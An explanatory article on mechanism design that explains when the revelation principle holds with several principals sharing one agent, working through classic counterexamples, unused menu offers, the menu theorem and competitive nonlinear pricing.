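# When the revelation principle holds with several principals: separable mechanisms, subgame perfection and counterexamples

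## The revelation principle with one seller, and what several sellers add

The revelation principle is a theorem of mechanism design, the part of economic theory that studies how to set rules for people who hold private information. To find what a seller could achieve with any contract, auction or price list, an economist needs to consider only schemes in which the buyer reports her private information and does best by reporting it truthfully. The theorem concerns a single designer. Suppose instead that two firms sell different goods, one a bicycle and the other a piano, to the same consumer. She knows what each good is worth to her, while the firms know only how likely the different valuations are. Each firm sets only its own terms. Can an economist studying this market still assume that each firm asks the consumer for her valuations and that she reports them truthfully?

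With several sellers, the revelation principle generally fails, because a firm's contract may include an offer that no consumer accepts but that deters the rival from changing its terms, and truthful reports never select such an offer. Gao and Luo (2026) proved in *Fair Commodity Taxation* that the principle holds when the consumer's utility, her payments and any taxes all separate firm by firm.

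### Types, messages and mechanisms

The principal, here usually a firm, designs and offers a contract. The agent, here the consumer, receives the offer and has private information called her type, written $\theta$. With one good on sale, the type is a single number, her valuation. With two goods, it is a pair $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, which economists call multidimensional. The principal knows the probability distribution $F$ of types but not the agent's type.

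A message is anything the agent can communicate to a principal, such as a bid, a tick on an order form or a long letter. A mechanism is a rule $\gamma$ that turns each message $m$ in some set $M$ into an outcome $\gamma(m)$, for example a quantity and a payment. The principal commits to the rule before the agent sends anything. *Competing Mechanisms* (Pommey, 2022) puts no restriction on $M$, so finding the best mechanism at first seems to require searching over every possible message set and, for each set, every possible rule.

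A direct mechanism is one whose only messages are reports of the agent's type, so that $M$ is the set $\Theta$ of types. It is incentive compatible if reporting the true type is optimal for every type:

$$u(\gamma(\theta),\theta)\;\ge\;u(\gamma(\theta'),\theta)\qquad\text{for all }\theta,\theta'\in\Theta,$$

where $u(x,\theta)$ is the payoff of type $\theta$ from outcome $x$. If the agent gets a quantity $q$ of one good and pays $t$, for instance, $u$ might be $\theta q-t$.

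Many direct mechanisms fail this test. For example, if a seller always hands over the good and charges the buyer whatever valuation she reports, a buyer with valuation 0.8 gains nothing by reporting honestly and 0.7 by reporting 0.1. Her best report is zero.

### The proof with one principal

Under the revelation principle for one principal, any mechanism, together with the agent's optimal behaviour in it, has an equivalent incentive-compatible direct mechanism. Every type gets the same outcome as in the original mechanism, so the principal earns the same payoff. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version in 1973. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), several groups of researchers then independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, in which players hold probabilistic beliefs about one another's information. The argument for the principle is short, and Martimort and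 Stole (2001) describe it in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* as pruning followed by indexing.

1. Take any mechanism $\gamma$ with message set $M$, and let $m(\theta)$ be the message that type $\theta$ sends. Because the agent behaves optimally, $u(\gamma(m(\theta)),\theta)\ge u(\gamma(m'),\theta)$ for every message $m'$ in $M$.
2. Delete every message that no type sends.
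3. Label each remaining message with the type or types that send it. This gives a direct mechanism, $\gamma^D(\theta)=\gamma(m(\theta))$.
4. Check that truth is optimal. An agent of type $\theta$ who reports $\theta'$ now receives $\gamma(m(\theta'))$. She could have had that outcome in the original mechanism by sending $m(\theta')$, and the inequality in step 1 shows that she does not prefer it.

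Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the same reasoning for many agents, who may also take hidden actions. A trustworthy mediator collects honest reports, works out how each person would have lied in the original institution, and carries out what those lies would have led to. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by departing from his own strategy in the original institution, which is impossible in equilibrium. For example, if a seller charges whatever value the buyer reports, every type reports zero and gets the good for free. The equivalent truthful mechanism gives the good away whatever the report, so no buyer has a reason to lie.

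Each mechanism has a direct counterpart with the same payoffs, so the best incentive-compatible direct mechanism is also the best mechanism overall. A researcher can solve for it and then "translate back" to a more realistic mechanism, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts it.

The later failures of the principle come from step 2, the deletion of unsent messages. With one principal, this deletion is harmless for two reasons. First, each type's chosen outcome remains available and is still the best for that type in the smaller set. Second, nobody else's behaviour depends on the deleted outcomes, since the principal has already committed to her rule and the agent was not going to use them. The second reason no longer holds when there is another firm, because its choice of terms may well depend on what the consumer could still obtain elsewhere.

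For example, suppose a seller has one good and the buyer's valuation is uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$. At a posted price $p$ the buyer purchases with probability $1-p$, so expected revenue is $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of $1/4$ at $p=1/2$. No other mechanism earns more. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, restate a classic theorem that, for a single good, the posted price that maximises $p(1-F(p))$ is optimal among all mechanisms, where $F$ is the distribution function of the buyer's valuation.

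Suppose the seller's order form has three options: "buy at 0.5", "buy nothing", and "pay 0.3 for a 50% chance of the good". A buyer with valuation $\theta$ gets $0.5\,\theta-0.3$ from the lottery. This is negative when $\theta$ is below 0.6, and above 0.6 it is less than the $\theta-0.5$ she gets by buying outright, so no type chooses the lottery. The direct mechanism can therefore omit it. Anyone who reports a valuation of at least 0.5 gets the good and pays 0.5, and everyone else gets nothing and pays nothing. Truthful reporting is optimal. For example, a buyer with valuation 0.7 gets 0.2 from any report of 0.5 or more and zero from any lower report, while a buyer with valuation 0.3 would lose 0.2 by reporting 0.5 or more.

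### From direct mechanism to price list

The taxation principle is the reverse move: for every incentive-compatible direct mechanism there is a price list that produces the same outcomes. Write the direct mechanism as a quantity $q(\theta)$ and a payment $p(\theta)$. Martimort and Stole obtain the price of a quantity by inverting the quantity rule to find the type and then looking up what that type pays,

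$$P(q)=p(\theta^{-1}(q)).$$

Many types may receive the same quantity, as all buyers above 0.5 do in the example, but they all pay the same price for it. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) proves this for auctions of several items. If two valuations led to the same bundle at different payments, a buyer whose valuation led to the higher payment would act as though she had the other valuation. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) trace the principle to work by Jean-Charles Rochet and Roger Guesnerie.

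A price list is a kind of menu, a set of outcomes from which the agent chooses with no other communication. Hart and Nisan move freely between menus and direct mechanisms. The outcomes of a mechanism form a menu, and any menu defines a mechanism once each type picks her best entry. But converting a menu into a direct mechanism and back drops any entry that no type chooses. The seller's order form, for example, comes back with a price of 0.5 for the good and zero for nothing, but no price for the 50% chance. The seller could add the lottery back at 0.3, or at any other price above 0.25, and no type would choose it. All of these menus give the same direct mechanism, so a single seller has no reason to prefer one over another.

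### Several principals and one agent

Common agency is a setting in which several principals contract with the same agent, each controlling only her own contract. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, analysed the case of risk-neutral principals who try, simultaneously and independently, to influence one agent. Besides firms with a shared customer, the model fits regulators who oversee the same company and lobbies that court the same politician. The game, in the form that Pavan and Calzolari and Feng (2026), in *Decomposing Common Agency*, use, runs as follows:

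- The agent learns her type.
- The principals simultaneously commit to mechanisms, without consulting one another.
- The agent sees all the mechanisms and sends a separate, private message to each principal.
- Each mechanism turns its message into an outcome, and everyone receives a payoff.

Pavan and Calzolari also allow the agent to take an action after sending her messages, such as choosing a policy. A consumer who only buys quantities at prices has no such action. Martimort and Stole distinguish intrinsic common agency, where the agent must sign with all the principals or with none, from delegated common agency, where she may sign with any subset. A regulated company is usually in the first position and a shopper in the second. Adding a "no good, no payment" option to each firm's mechanism accounts for the shopper's freedom to turn down any firm.

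In Martimort and Stole's model, the bicycle firm decides how many bicycles the consumer gets and what she pays for them, but it cannot contract over pianos, so it cannot offer a discount to customers who buy no piano. Pavan and Calzolari allow contracts in some applications to reward the agent for observable actions that involve other principals, but they too rule out contracts whose terms depend on a rival's contract or mechanism. The consumer's message to the bicycle firm, however, can contain anything, including what the piano firm has offered. Pommey calls this knowledge the agent's market information. It is not part of her type, and it can affect the bicycle firm's outcome only through her message. In a direct mechanism she reports only her type, so she cannot pass this information on.

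### Equilibrium after offers that nobody makes

Suppose the two valuations are each uniform on $[0,1]$, the consumer's payoff is the sum of her gains on the two goods, and both firms charge 0.5. For these prices to form an equilibrium, the bicycle firm must not gain by charging, say, 0.6. Whether it gains depends on what the consumer would do at prices of 0.6 and 0.5, which she never sees in this equilibrium. If she buys a bicycle whenever it is worth at least 0.6 to her, the deviation earns $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ instead of 0.25, so the firm keeps its price at 0.5.

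Suppose the consumer instead plans to boycott any firm that charges more than 0.1. Each firm then does best to charge exactly 0.1, and the three plans are mutual best responses, so they form a Nash equilibrium. But the boycott is an empty threat, because a consumer who values the bicycle at 0.8 and finds it priced at 0.5 gains 0.3 by buying it. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring strategies to be optimal after every history, including after offers that no firm makes in equilibrium.

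Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is the version of subgame perfect equilibrium for games with private information. For common agency, Feng states it as two conditions. First, for every type and every possible profile of menus, the agent picks a combination of outcomes that maximises her payoff. Second, each principal's menu maximises that principal's expected payoff, given the strategies of the other principals and the agent. Gao and Luo use subgame perfect equilibrium, but the requirements are the same here because the consumer moves last, knows her own type and has seen every offer. The firms move before learning anything, so they have no beliefs to revise.

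Feng contrasts the requirement that the plan cover "every possible profile" with a weaker approach in the literature, which tests each firm's menu against its rivals' equilibrium menus and does not require a complete plan for the consumer. The stronger definition requires a single plan to cover all possible deviations by all the firms, including what the consumer does when she is indifferent. This definition is the natural one for asking whether direct mechanisms suffice, because replacing a firm's menu with a smaller one can leave every purchase on the equilibrium path unchanged but alter what the consumer would do after a rival's deviation.

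### Additive separability

A payoff is additively separable if it is a sum of terms, each depending on one firm's contract only. In Gao and Luo's model, leaving taxes aside, a consumer of type $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$ who buys quantity $q_i$ from firm $i$ and pays it $t_i$ has the payoff

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\theta_i v_i(q_i)-t_i\bigr],$$

where $v_i$ converts the quantity of good $i$ into consumption value. A tax or subsidy on each good, set by the quantity of that good alone, adds one more term inside the brackets and keeps the sum intact.

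Consider a consumer who values the bicycle at 0.7 and the piano at 0.4, when both are priced at 0.5. With an additively separable payoff, she buys only the bicycle and gains 0.2. The bicycle's price has no effect on her decision about the piano. Now suppose that owning both goods gives her an extra 0.2. Buying both yields $0.7+0.4+0.2-1=0.3$, so she buys both. If the bicycle's price then rises to 0.9, the pair yields $-0.1$, and so does the piano on its own. She buys nothing, and the piano firm loses a sale even though its own price hasn't changed. Pavan and Calzolari trace the problem with the revelation principle to this kind of dependence, in which the agent's ranking of one principal's contracts depends on what the others have offered her as well as on her type.

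Additive separability restricts payoffs but not the distribution of valuations. Gao and Luo allow people who value one good highly to be more likely to value the other highly too. Even when a buyer's values add up, a single seller who owns both goods can gain by pricing them jointly. For any fraction, however small, Hart and Nisan construct correlated valuations for two goods such that selling the goods separately earns less than that fraction of the best attainable revenue. The single seller earns the rest by pricing combinations of the goods, including lotteries over them, which two firms cannot do if they cannot contract on each other's sales.

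## 1982 to 2002: how truthful direct mechanisms fail with several principals

In 1982 Roger Myerson published an example in which two principals have no equilibrium in truthful direct mechanisms. According to Martimort and Stole, he did not spell out what the example meant for the revelation principle. They took up that question in a 1993 draft, which they developed into their 2002 *Econometrica* article.

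The proof for one principal deletes every message that no type sends and labels the rest by type. Martimort and Stole find that with several principals it can fail in three ways:

- The agent may have been using her messages to coordinate the principals' outcomes at random, which reports of her type cannot do.
- One principal may gain by getting the agent to lie to another, so that no truthful equilibrium exists.
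- A deleted message may have been deterring a rival from changing her contract.

They consider the random coordination a minor difficulty and the lost deterrence the most important problem in economic applications.

### Random outcomes that the agent coordinates

Suppose two firms must each deliver something to the same consumer, on Monday or Tuesday. She has only one possible type. She and the firms each get a payoff of 1 if the deliveries come on the same day and 0 otherwise. If each firm lets her choose the day, she can toss a coin and tell both firms the same day. The deliveries then always come together, half the time on Monday and half the time on Tuesday.

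In a direct mechanism, a consumer with one possible type has only one thing to report, so each firm must pick the day itself. Both firms could always pick Monday, but if they toss separate coins, they pick different days half the time. No pair of direct mechanisms makes the firms always pick the same day while picking each of the two days half the time. Martimort and Stole solve this by adding a randomising device to the consumer's type. If her type includes the result of a coin toss, she can truthfully report it to both firms.

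Pavan and Calzolari doubt that such outcomes matter much in practice. The agent tosses a coin only when she is indifferent, and usually some principal would rather break the tie. Suppose firm 1 earns 2 when both deliveries come on Monday and 1 when both come on Tuesday, while firm 2 earns the reverse. With the coin toss, each firm earns 1.5 on average. But if firm 1 removes Tuesday from its order form, the consumer picks Monday with both firms, and firm 1 earns 2.

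### Myerson's example: no truthful equilibrium

Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) restate Myerson's example in *Interacting mechanisms*. Two principals each have their own agent, so this is not common agency. Each agent is independently of type α or type β with equal probability. Each principal asks her agent for a report and then takes one of three actions. Each cell of the table lists the principal's payoff first and her agent's second.

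| Principal's action | Her agent is type α | Her agent is type β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6, 1 | 0, z |
| b | 0, z | 6, 1 |
| c | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |

The principal earns 6 if her action matches the type, a for α and b for β. Action c earns her 5 whatever the type. Her agent gets 1 from a match, z from a mismatch and 0 from c.

The two pairs affect each other only through z. For agent 1, z is 1 if principal 2 chooses c, and 2 otherwise. For agent 2, z is 2 if principal 1 chooses c, and 1 otherwise.

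If z is 1, an agent is indifferent between a match and a mismatch. By the usual convention an indifferent agent tells the truth, so her principal can match and earn 6. If there is any chance that z is 2, the agent strictly prefers a mismatch and would lie to get one. Her principal then does best to choose c whatever the report. To see this, let $\bar z>1$ be the expected value of z. Let $m$ be the probability of a match when the agent is α plus the probability of a match when she is β, and let $w$ be the same sum for mismatches. Adding the two types' truth-telling conditions gives

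$$(\bar z-1)(w-m)\ge 0,$$

so mismatches must be at least as likely as matches. Compared with c, a match gains the principal 1 and a mismatch costs her 5. Her expected payoff is therefore

$$5+\tfrac12(m-5w)\;\le\;5-2w\;\le\;5.$$

Now look for a pair of truthful mechanisms in which each is optimal given the other.

1. Suppose principal 2 always chooses c. Then z is 1 for agent 1, and principal 1 matches. But since principal 1 never chooses c, z is also 1 for agent 2, and principal 2 would rather match and earn 6.
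2. Suppose principal 2 sometimes chooses a or b. Then agent 1 would lie to get a mismatch, so principal 1 always chooses c. That makes z equal to 2 for agent 2, and principal 2 does best by always choosing c.

Both cases end in a contradiction, so no such pair exists. Randomising does not resolve the cycle here, although it can in games like matching pennies. Even a tiny probability that principal 2 chooses a or b makes agent 1 lie, and principal 1's matching mechanism then fails completely.

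The result depends on requiring an indifferent agent to be honest. Forges and colleagues find that the example has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium when principals may offer any mechanism and agents may give any optimal response. In one such equilibrium, both principals always choose c. If principal 1 switched to matching, agent 1 would be indifferent and could report α whatever her type, so principal 1 would always choose a and earn 3 on average. Whatever mechanism principal 1 offers, both types of agent 1 can send the message that makes c least likely, so principal 1 earns at most 5.

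Myerson's own answer was a weaker concept, quasi-equilibrium. A principal may have a better mechanism available in a quasi-equilibrium, provided that an arbitrarily small change in the other principal's mechanism would make the agents stop cooperating with the better one. Always choosing c is therefore a quasi-equilibrium. Myerson proved that a quasi-equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of types and actions are finite.

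This kind of failure doesn't require private information either. Forges and colleagues give a version in which each agent has one type and chooses between two actions, a and b, while the principals can only make recommendations. Each principal gets 1 if her agent plays a and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 is willing to play a only if agent 2 is certain to play b, and agent 2 is willing to play a only if agent 1 is certain to play a. The principals' best recommendations follow the same cycle as before.

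### A lie that carries news about the other firm

Peck (1997) showed in *A Note on Competing Mechanisms and the Revelation Principle* that a lie to one firm can also contain information about its rival. Three consumers see the mechanisms of two firms and then each choose one firm to visit. There is one consumer of each type, red, green and blue, named after their favourite colours. Firm 2 has one unit to give away, and it randomly either paints the unit in one type's colour and reserves it for that type, or destroys it. Firm 1 sells one unit for \$1 or \$2, depending on who turns up and what types they report. Blue values firm 1's unit at more than \$2.50.

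Suppose red and blue are both at firm 1. If firm 2 has reserved its unit for green, green has gone there, so blue can safely claim to be green at firm 1 and get the unit for \$1. If firm 2 has destroyed its unit, green may have come to firm 1 as well. Firm 1 sells to nobody when two consumers claim to be green, so blue tells the truth and pays \$2.

If blue always told the truth, firm 1 would receive the same two reports, red and blue, in both cases, so it could not charge her \$1 in one and \$2 in the other. No truthful direct mechanism gives the same outcomes, because firm 1 could learn what firm 2 had done only from blue's lie.

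Peck notes that the example relies on firm 2's random choice. If neither firm's mechanism is random, the consumers learn nothing new when the firms announce them, and a set of truthful mechanisms can reproduce the consumers' behaviour. But Peck takes the mechanisms as given and does not ask whether a firm would want to change its own. Martimort and Stole do consider this in their main example, where the revelation principle fails without any randomness.

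### The Martimort and Stole game

Two principals share one agent, who has only one possible type. Each principal controls one action, which can be A, B or C. Each cell of the table gives the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent, in that order.

| | Principal 2: A | Principal 2: B | Principal 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: A** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| **Principal 1: B** | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
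| **Principal 1: C** | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each principal offers the menu {B, C}. The agent gets 1 from (B, B) and 0 from the other three combinations, so she takes B from both, and everyone earns 1. To see whether this is an equilibrium, we hold principal 1's menu at {B, C} and check all seven menus principal 2 could offer.

| Principal 2 offers | The agent's choice | Principal 2 earns |
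|---|---|---|
| {B, C} | (B, B) | 1 |
| {B} | (B, B) | 1 |
| {C} | (B, C) or (C, C) | 0 |
| {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} or {A, B, C} | (C, A) | −1 |

Whenever principal 2 offers A, the agent can get 10 by combining it with C from principal 1, and nothing else gives her more than 2. Principal 2 then loses 1. None of the seven menus earns principal 2 more than 1, and since the game is symmetric, the same is true of principal 1. The two menus therefore form an equilibrium.

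With direct mechanisms, (B, B) is not an equilibrium outcome. The agent has only one type to report, so it has no choice to make, and each principal commits to one action. If both commit to B, principal 2 can switch to A. Principal 1 is still committed to B, so the outcome becomes (B, A), and principal 2 earns 2 instead of 1.

(C, C) is the only one of the nine cells from which neither principal can gain by changing her action. If principal 2 switches from C to A, she gets −1, and if she switches to B, she still gets 0. Deleting an option that nobody was using has therefore left all three players worse off, since each gets 0 at (C, C) but 1 at (B, B).

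Both principals need to keep C on their menus. If principal 2 offered only B, principal 1 could switch to A and earn 2. The threat is also credible, as Pommey points out. After principal 2 switches to A, the agent takes C because it gives her 10 rather than 2. Principal 1 then earns 5, so she has no reason to regret offering C.

A form with two boxes, marked B and C, would have the same effect as the menu. In equilibrium the agent ticks B on both forms. If principal 2 switches to A, the agent ticks C on principal 1's form, so her message to principal 1 depends on principal 2's offer. A report of her type leaves out this market information. Martimort and Stole instead studied menus directly, an approach that became known as the menu theorem.

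### Why the unused option works

An unused offer is a menu item that no type chooses in equilibrium but that the agent may choose after a rival deviates. Pavan and Calzolari call these items "latent" contracts, and Feng calls them "strategic shields" against a rival's deviations. In the game above, option C is an unused offer on both menus.

It works because the agent's ranking of principal 1's actions changes with what principal 2 does:

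| Principal 2's action | Agent's payoff from A, B and C of principal 1 | Agent's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 10 | C, then B, then A |
| B | 2, 1, 0 | A, then B, then C |
| C | 10, 0, 0 | A, then B and C equally |

When principal 2 moves from B to A, the agent's ranking reverses completely. If she had preferred B to C whatever principal 2 did, she would never have switched to C, and principal 2 could have moved to A without being punished.

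The agent has no private information in this game, so the failure does not arise from screening (designing a menu so that different types pick different items). A principal who knew everything about the agent would still want to keep C on the menu.

Martimort and Stole remark that insisting on direct mechanisms may also create equilibria that would not otherwise exist, and their table contains one. Suppose each principal has to commit to a single action and draws it at random: A with probability 1/12, B with probability 5/12 and C with probability 1/2. Against such a rival, each of the three actions earns 5/12 on average, so neither principal has a reason to change. But if principal 1 may offer a menu, she can offer {B, C}. The agent sees what principal 2 has drawn before she chooses. She takes C from principal 1 if the draw is A, which earns principal 1 5, and B if the draw is B, which earns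 her 1. If the draw is C, principal 1 gets 0 either way. Her expected payoff is

$$\tfrac1{12}\times5+\tfrac5{12}\times1+\tfrac12\times0=\tfrac{10}{12},$$

twice what she had before. The random equilibrium exists only as long as menus are off the table.

The (B, B) equilibrium depends on Martimort and Stole's assumption that a contract cannot specify a lottery over actions, which they make partly because a court would find it hard to check whether a principal had randomised. Suppose principal 2 could offer a contract that gives A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The agent would then get $0.1\times2+0.9\times1=1.1$ by taking B from principal 1, and only $0.1\times10=1$ by taking C. She would choose B rather than punish principal 2 by taking C, and principal 2 would earn 1.1 instead of 1. The two {B, C} menus therefore no longer form an equilibrium when lotteries are allowed.

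### Unused offers between competing firms

In the table, each principal's payoff depends directly on the other's action. But unused offers can also deter firms that care only about their own sales. Suppose two firms sell the same good to a consumer who values one unit at 6 and two units at 10, and has no use for a third. Each firm can make its first unit for free and a second for 5. The firms know all this, so the consumer again has only one type.

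If each firm can make only one offer, each sells one unit at a price of 4, which is the value a second unit adds for the consumer. Prices of 3 would not be an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its price to just under 4 and still sell its unit.

Now suppose each firm offers one unit for 3 or two units for 6. The consumer can get two units for 6 by buying both from the same firm or one from each, and suppose she buys one from each. If firm 2 raises the price of a single unit to 3.5, buying one from each firm costs her 6.5, so she buys both from firm 1 for 6 and firm 2 loses its sale. Firm 2 would not gain by selling her two units either, since it could charge at most 6 and would keep only 1 after costs. Each firm therefore leaves its price at 3. The consumer doesn't buy either two-unit offer, but these offers raise her gain from 2 to 4 and cut each firm's profit from 4 to 3.

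Martimort and Stole encountered the same issue in their earlier work on firms that post price schedules. A schedule can include prices for quantities that nobody buys in equilibrium. Martimort found in 1992 that these extra prices can change the set of equilibria when the goods are substitutes, as they are here. Stole, in a 1991 paper, assumed that preferences were concave enough for the extra prices not to matter. Some unused offers never matter, such as the higher of two prices for the same quantity from the same firm, which the consumer will not pay whatever the rival does.

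In another of Martimort and Stole's games, unused offers have no effect. The agent's type $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each principal $i$ chooses an action $d_i$ of 0 or 1. The agent's payoff is $\theta(d_1+d_2)$, principal 1's is $\theta(d_1-d_2)$, and principal 2's is $\theta(d_2-d_1)$. Each principal would like the agent to lie to the other. When $\theta$ is $+1$, for instance, principal 1 would gain 1 if the agent asked principal 2 for action 0 instead of 1. But principal 1 cannot induce this, because the agent's gain from $d_2$ does not depend on $d_1$.

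Each principal does best to offer both actions. The agent takes 1 from each when $\theta$ is $+1$ and 0 from each when it is $-1$, as she would if both principals asked for her type and she reported it truthfully. Her ranking of one principal's actions never depends on what the other principal does. Later work on weak separability turned this property into a general condition.

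## 1999 to 2010: menus and richer reports as replacements

With several principals, a report of the agent's type leaves out what she knows about the market. Peters (2011), in *On the Revelation Principle and Reciprocal Mechanisms in Competing Mechanism Games*, traces the first suggested solution to Preston McAfee's remark in 1993 that a model should define agents' types broadly enough to include the mechanisms they have seen.

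### Reporting the rivals' mechanisms

Taken literally, McAfee's suggestion means that each firm asks the consumer for her type and a description of the other firms' mechanisms. This is a problem because a rival's mechanism may also require her to describe the first firm's mechanism.

Suppose two firms can each charge a high or a low price, and the consumer has only one type. A firm that asks her nothing has two mechanisms, "always high" and "always low". If it asks her which of the two its rival is using, it has four, because it can now also match the rival's price or do the opposite. But the rival can do the same, and neither "always high" nor "always low" describes a rival that matches. The firm therefore needs to allow four possible reports instead of two, and with two possible prices for each report it has $2^4=16$ mechanisms. Describing all of those takes 16 reports, which give $2^{16}=65{,}536$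 mechanisms. Every enlargement of the set of reports creates mechanisms that the set cannot describe. Economists call this the infinite regress problem.

Epstein and Peters (1999), in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, solved this problem by showing that the sequence of enlargements converges to a universal message space. Roughly, a message in this space describes the rival's mechanism at every level of detail, so one more level adds nothing. When firms use this space, the agent truthfully reports both her ordinary type and her market information, and a revelation principle holds again.

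The mechanisms built on this space form a universal set, which contains a copy of any set of mechanisms a modeller might allow. Epstein and Peters use this set to test robustness. An equilibrium of a particular model is robust if and only if it is still an equilibrium when firms can choose from the universal set. The random equilibrium in Martimort and Stole's game is not robust, because it disappears once a principal can offer a menu.

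The drawback of universal types is their complexity. Even if the agent has only two or three ordinary types, her universal types are infinite-dimensional, so no finite list of numbers describes them. In 2011, Peters called McAfee's idea "right, but unusable".

### The menu theorem

With a single agent, the revelation principle has a simpler replacement. Peters (2001), in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, and Martimort and Stole independently proved that an economist can ignore communication and let each principal offer a menu. This is the menu theorem, which Martimort and Stole call the delegation principle.

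In the general game, principals may offer mechanisms with any messages, while in the menu game they may offer only menus. If every menu is also available in the general game, perhaps in another form, then the perfect Bayesian equilibria of the two games produce the same set of rules assigning outcomes to the agent's types. If mechanisms can produce lotteries, the menus must be able to contain lotteries too.

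The proof that menus are enough runs as follows.

1. Take an equilibrium of the general game. Replace each mechanism $\gamma_i$ with the menu of everything that some message can obtain, $T_i=\{\gamma_i(m):m\in M_i\}$. This includes what the agent could obtain with messages that no type sends.
2. Two mechanisms may give the same menu, like an order form in English and the same form in French. Let each principal offer $T_i$ with the total probability she gave to all the mechanisms that lead to it.
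3. Let the agent pick the outcomes that her messages used to obtain. If a principal was choosing at random between the English and French forms, and the agent responded differently to each, the agent now randomises herself with the same probabilities.
4. For each menu that no principal offers in equilibrium, select one mechanism that leads to it, and let the agent choose what she would have chosen under that mechanism.
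5. The agent's choices are still optimal, because she has exactly the same outcomes to choose from.
6. A principal who deviates to another menu gets what she would have got by deviating to the corresponding mechanism in the general game. That deviation did not pay, so this one does not pay either.

Step 1 removes only the wording of the messages. It keeps the outcomes of unsent messages, which the proof of the revelation principle discards. A rival who considers changing her contract in step 6 therefore expects the agent to respond as before.

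Peters (2000), in *Negotiation and Take it or Leave it in Common Agency*, illustrates such an offer with a model of competing lenders adapted from one by Christine Parlour and Uday Rajan. Suppose every loan is for 100. A borrower can turn her first 100 into 200 but has no productive use for more. She either repays everything she owes or defaults on all of it, in which case she keeps 35% of what she borrowed. Without a loan she would take a job that pays 75.

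Lender 1 offers a loan for a repayment of 125, which leaves the borrower with 75, just enough for her to accept. The menu also includes a second loan for a repayment of 180. She doesn't take the second loan in equilibrium because borrowing 200 and defaulting would give her only 70.

Lender 2 might try to attract the borrower by asking for a repayment of 115, which would leave her with 85. But the borrower could then take all three loans, default, and keep 35% of 300, which is 105. That is more than the 100 she would have after repaying an interest-free loan from lender 2. Lender 2 would therefore lose money at any interest rate and stays out, so lender 1 earns 25. If lender 1 removed the second loan, the borrower could keep at most 70 by defaulting, so she would accept lender 2's offer and repay it. A direct mechanism cannot include the second loan, because the borrower has only one type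 to report.

Menus add equilibria and often preserve existing ones. Peters proves that when the agent has no private information, any equilibrium in which each principal makes a single offer and nobody randomises is still an equilibrium when menus are available. If her rivals each offer one fixed contract, a principal gains nothing by adding items to her own menu, since she could have offered the best of them directly.

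### What menus leave open

Menus are not universal in Epstein and Peters's sense. Peters points out that the same menu can lead to different behaviour when it is offered in different ways. For example, a consumer who is indifferent between two items might pick one from a printed list and the other when a salesperson asks her what she wants. A firm might then gain by hiring a salesperson, even though the menu is the same. Menu equilibria are therefore only weakly robust. If principals can use more elaborate mechanisms, at least one of the agent's optimal ways of responding preserves the equilibrium, but others may not.

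The menus in Peters's theorem can also be more complex than a price list. If the agent takes an action after dealing with the principals, such as deciding how hard to work, a principal may want to offer her a lottery and a hint about its result, so each menu item has to specify both the lottery and the hint.

The set of possible menus is also very large. A principal with three possible outcomes has seven menus, one with ten outcomes has 1,023, and a firm that can choose any quantity and any price can offer any set of points in the plane. Restricting communication shrinks the set. In Martimort and Stole's version, a principal who can receive only two different messages can offer at most two items. But the theorem doesn't specify which menus a researcher should try or what the agent will pick from them.

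### Best replies with ordinary direct mechanisms

A principal who takes her rivals' menus as given faces an ordinary problem with one principal, and the revelation principle applies to it. To set up this problem for firm $i$, Martimort and Stole compute the consumer's indirect utility, which is the most she can get from a quantity $q_i$ at price $p_i$ once she has made her best purchase from the rival:

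$$\hat U(q_i,p_i,\theta)=\max_{q_j\in Q_j}U\bigl(q_i,p_i,q_j,P_j(q_j),\theta\bigr).$$

Here $Q_j$ is the set of quantities the rival offers and $P_j$ is its price schedule. Firm $i$ can treat $\hat U$ as the payoff of a consumer who deals only with firm $i$, and look for the best incentive-compatible direct mechanism. Deleting unsent messages does not affect this calculation, because the rival's menu is fixed.

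The consumer again values one unit at 6 and two at 10, and each of the two firms can make a first unit at no cost and a second for 5. If firm 1 offers one unit for 3 or two units for 6, firm 2 can work out what the consumer would pay for its units.

| Units from firm 2 | Consumer's best purchase from firm 1 | Her payoff before paying firm 2 | Most that firm 2 can charge | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
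| 0 | Two for 6 | 4 | – | – |
| 1 | One for 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | None | 10 | 6 | 1 |

Firm 2 does best by selling one unit for 3. If firm 1 dropped its two-unit offer, the consumer would get only 3 without firm 2, and firm 2 could charge 4 for a unit. Firm 1's unused offer therefore affects firm 2's problem through $\hat U$.

This calculation doesn't determine which unused offers firm 2 should include on its menu. As long as the consumer buys one unit from each firm, firm 2 earns 3 whether or not it also offers two units for 6. But without that offer, firm 1 would raise its price. A researcher can find each firm's best reply with a direct mechanism, but must then look for unused offers that make the two best replies consistent with each other.

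Pavan and Calzolari note that an indifferent agent may not make the choice the principal wants, so the payoff from this calculation is in general only an upper limit. In their model of competing sellers, a firm can get as close to the limit as it likes, partly because it doesn't care what the consumer buys from the other firm.

### Price schedules

For firms that sell quantities, a menu reduces to a price schedule. In *Three Principles of Competitive Nonlinear Pricing*, Page and Monteiro (2001) developed the theory for firms competing in nonlinear prices, which need not be proportional to quantity. Under their competitive taxation principle, any incentive-compatible direct mechanism corresponds to a unique profile of nonlinear price schedules. In another version of the paper, they show that competing firms lose nothing by offering only menus, which they call "contract catalogs". This result,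 their implementation principle, is the counterpart of the menu theorem.

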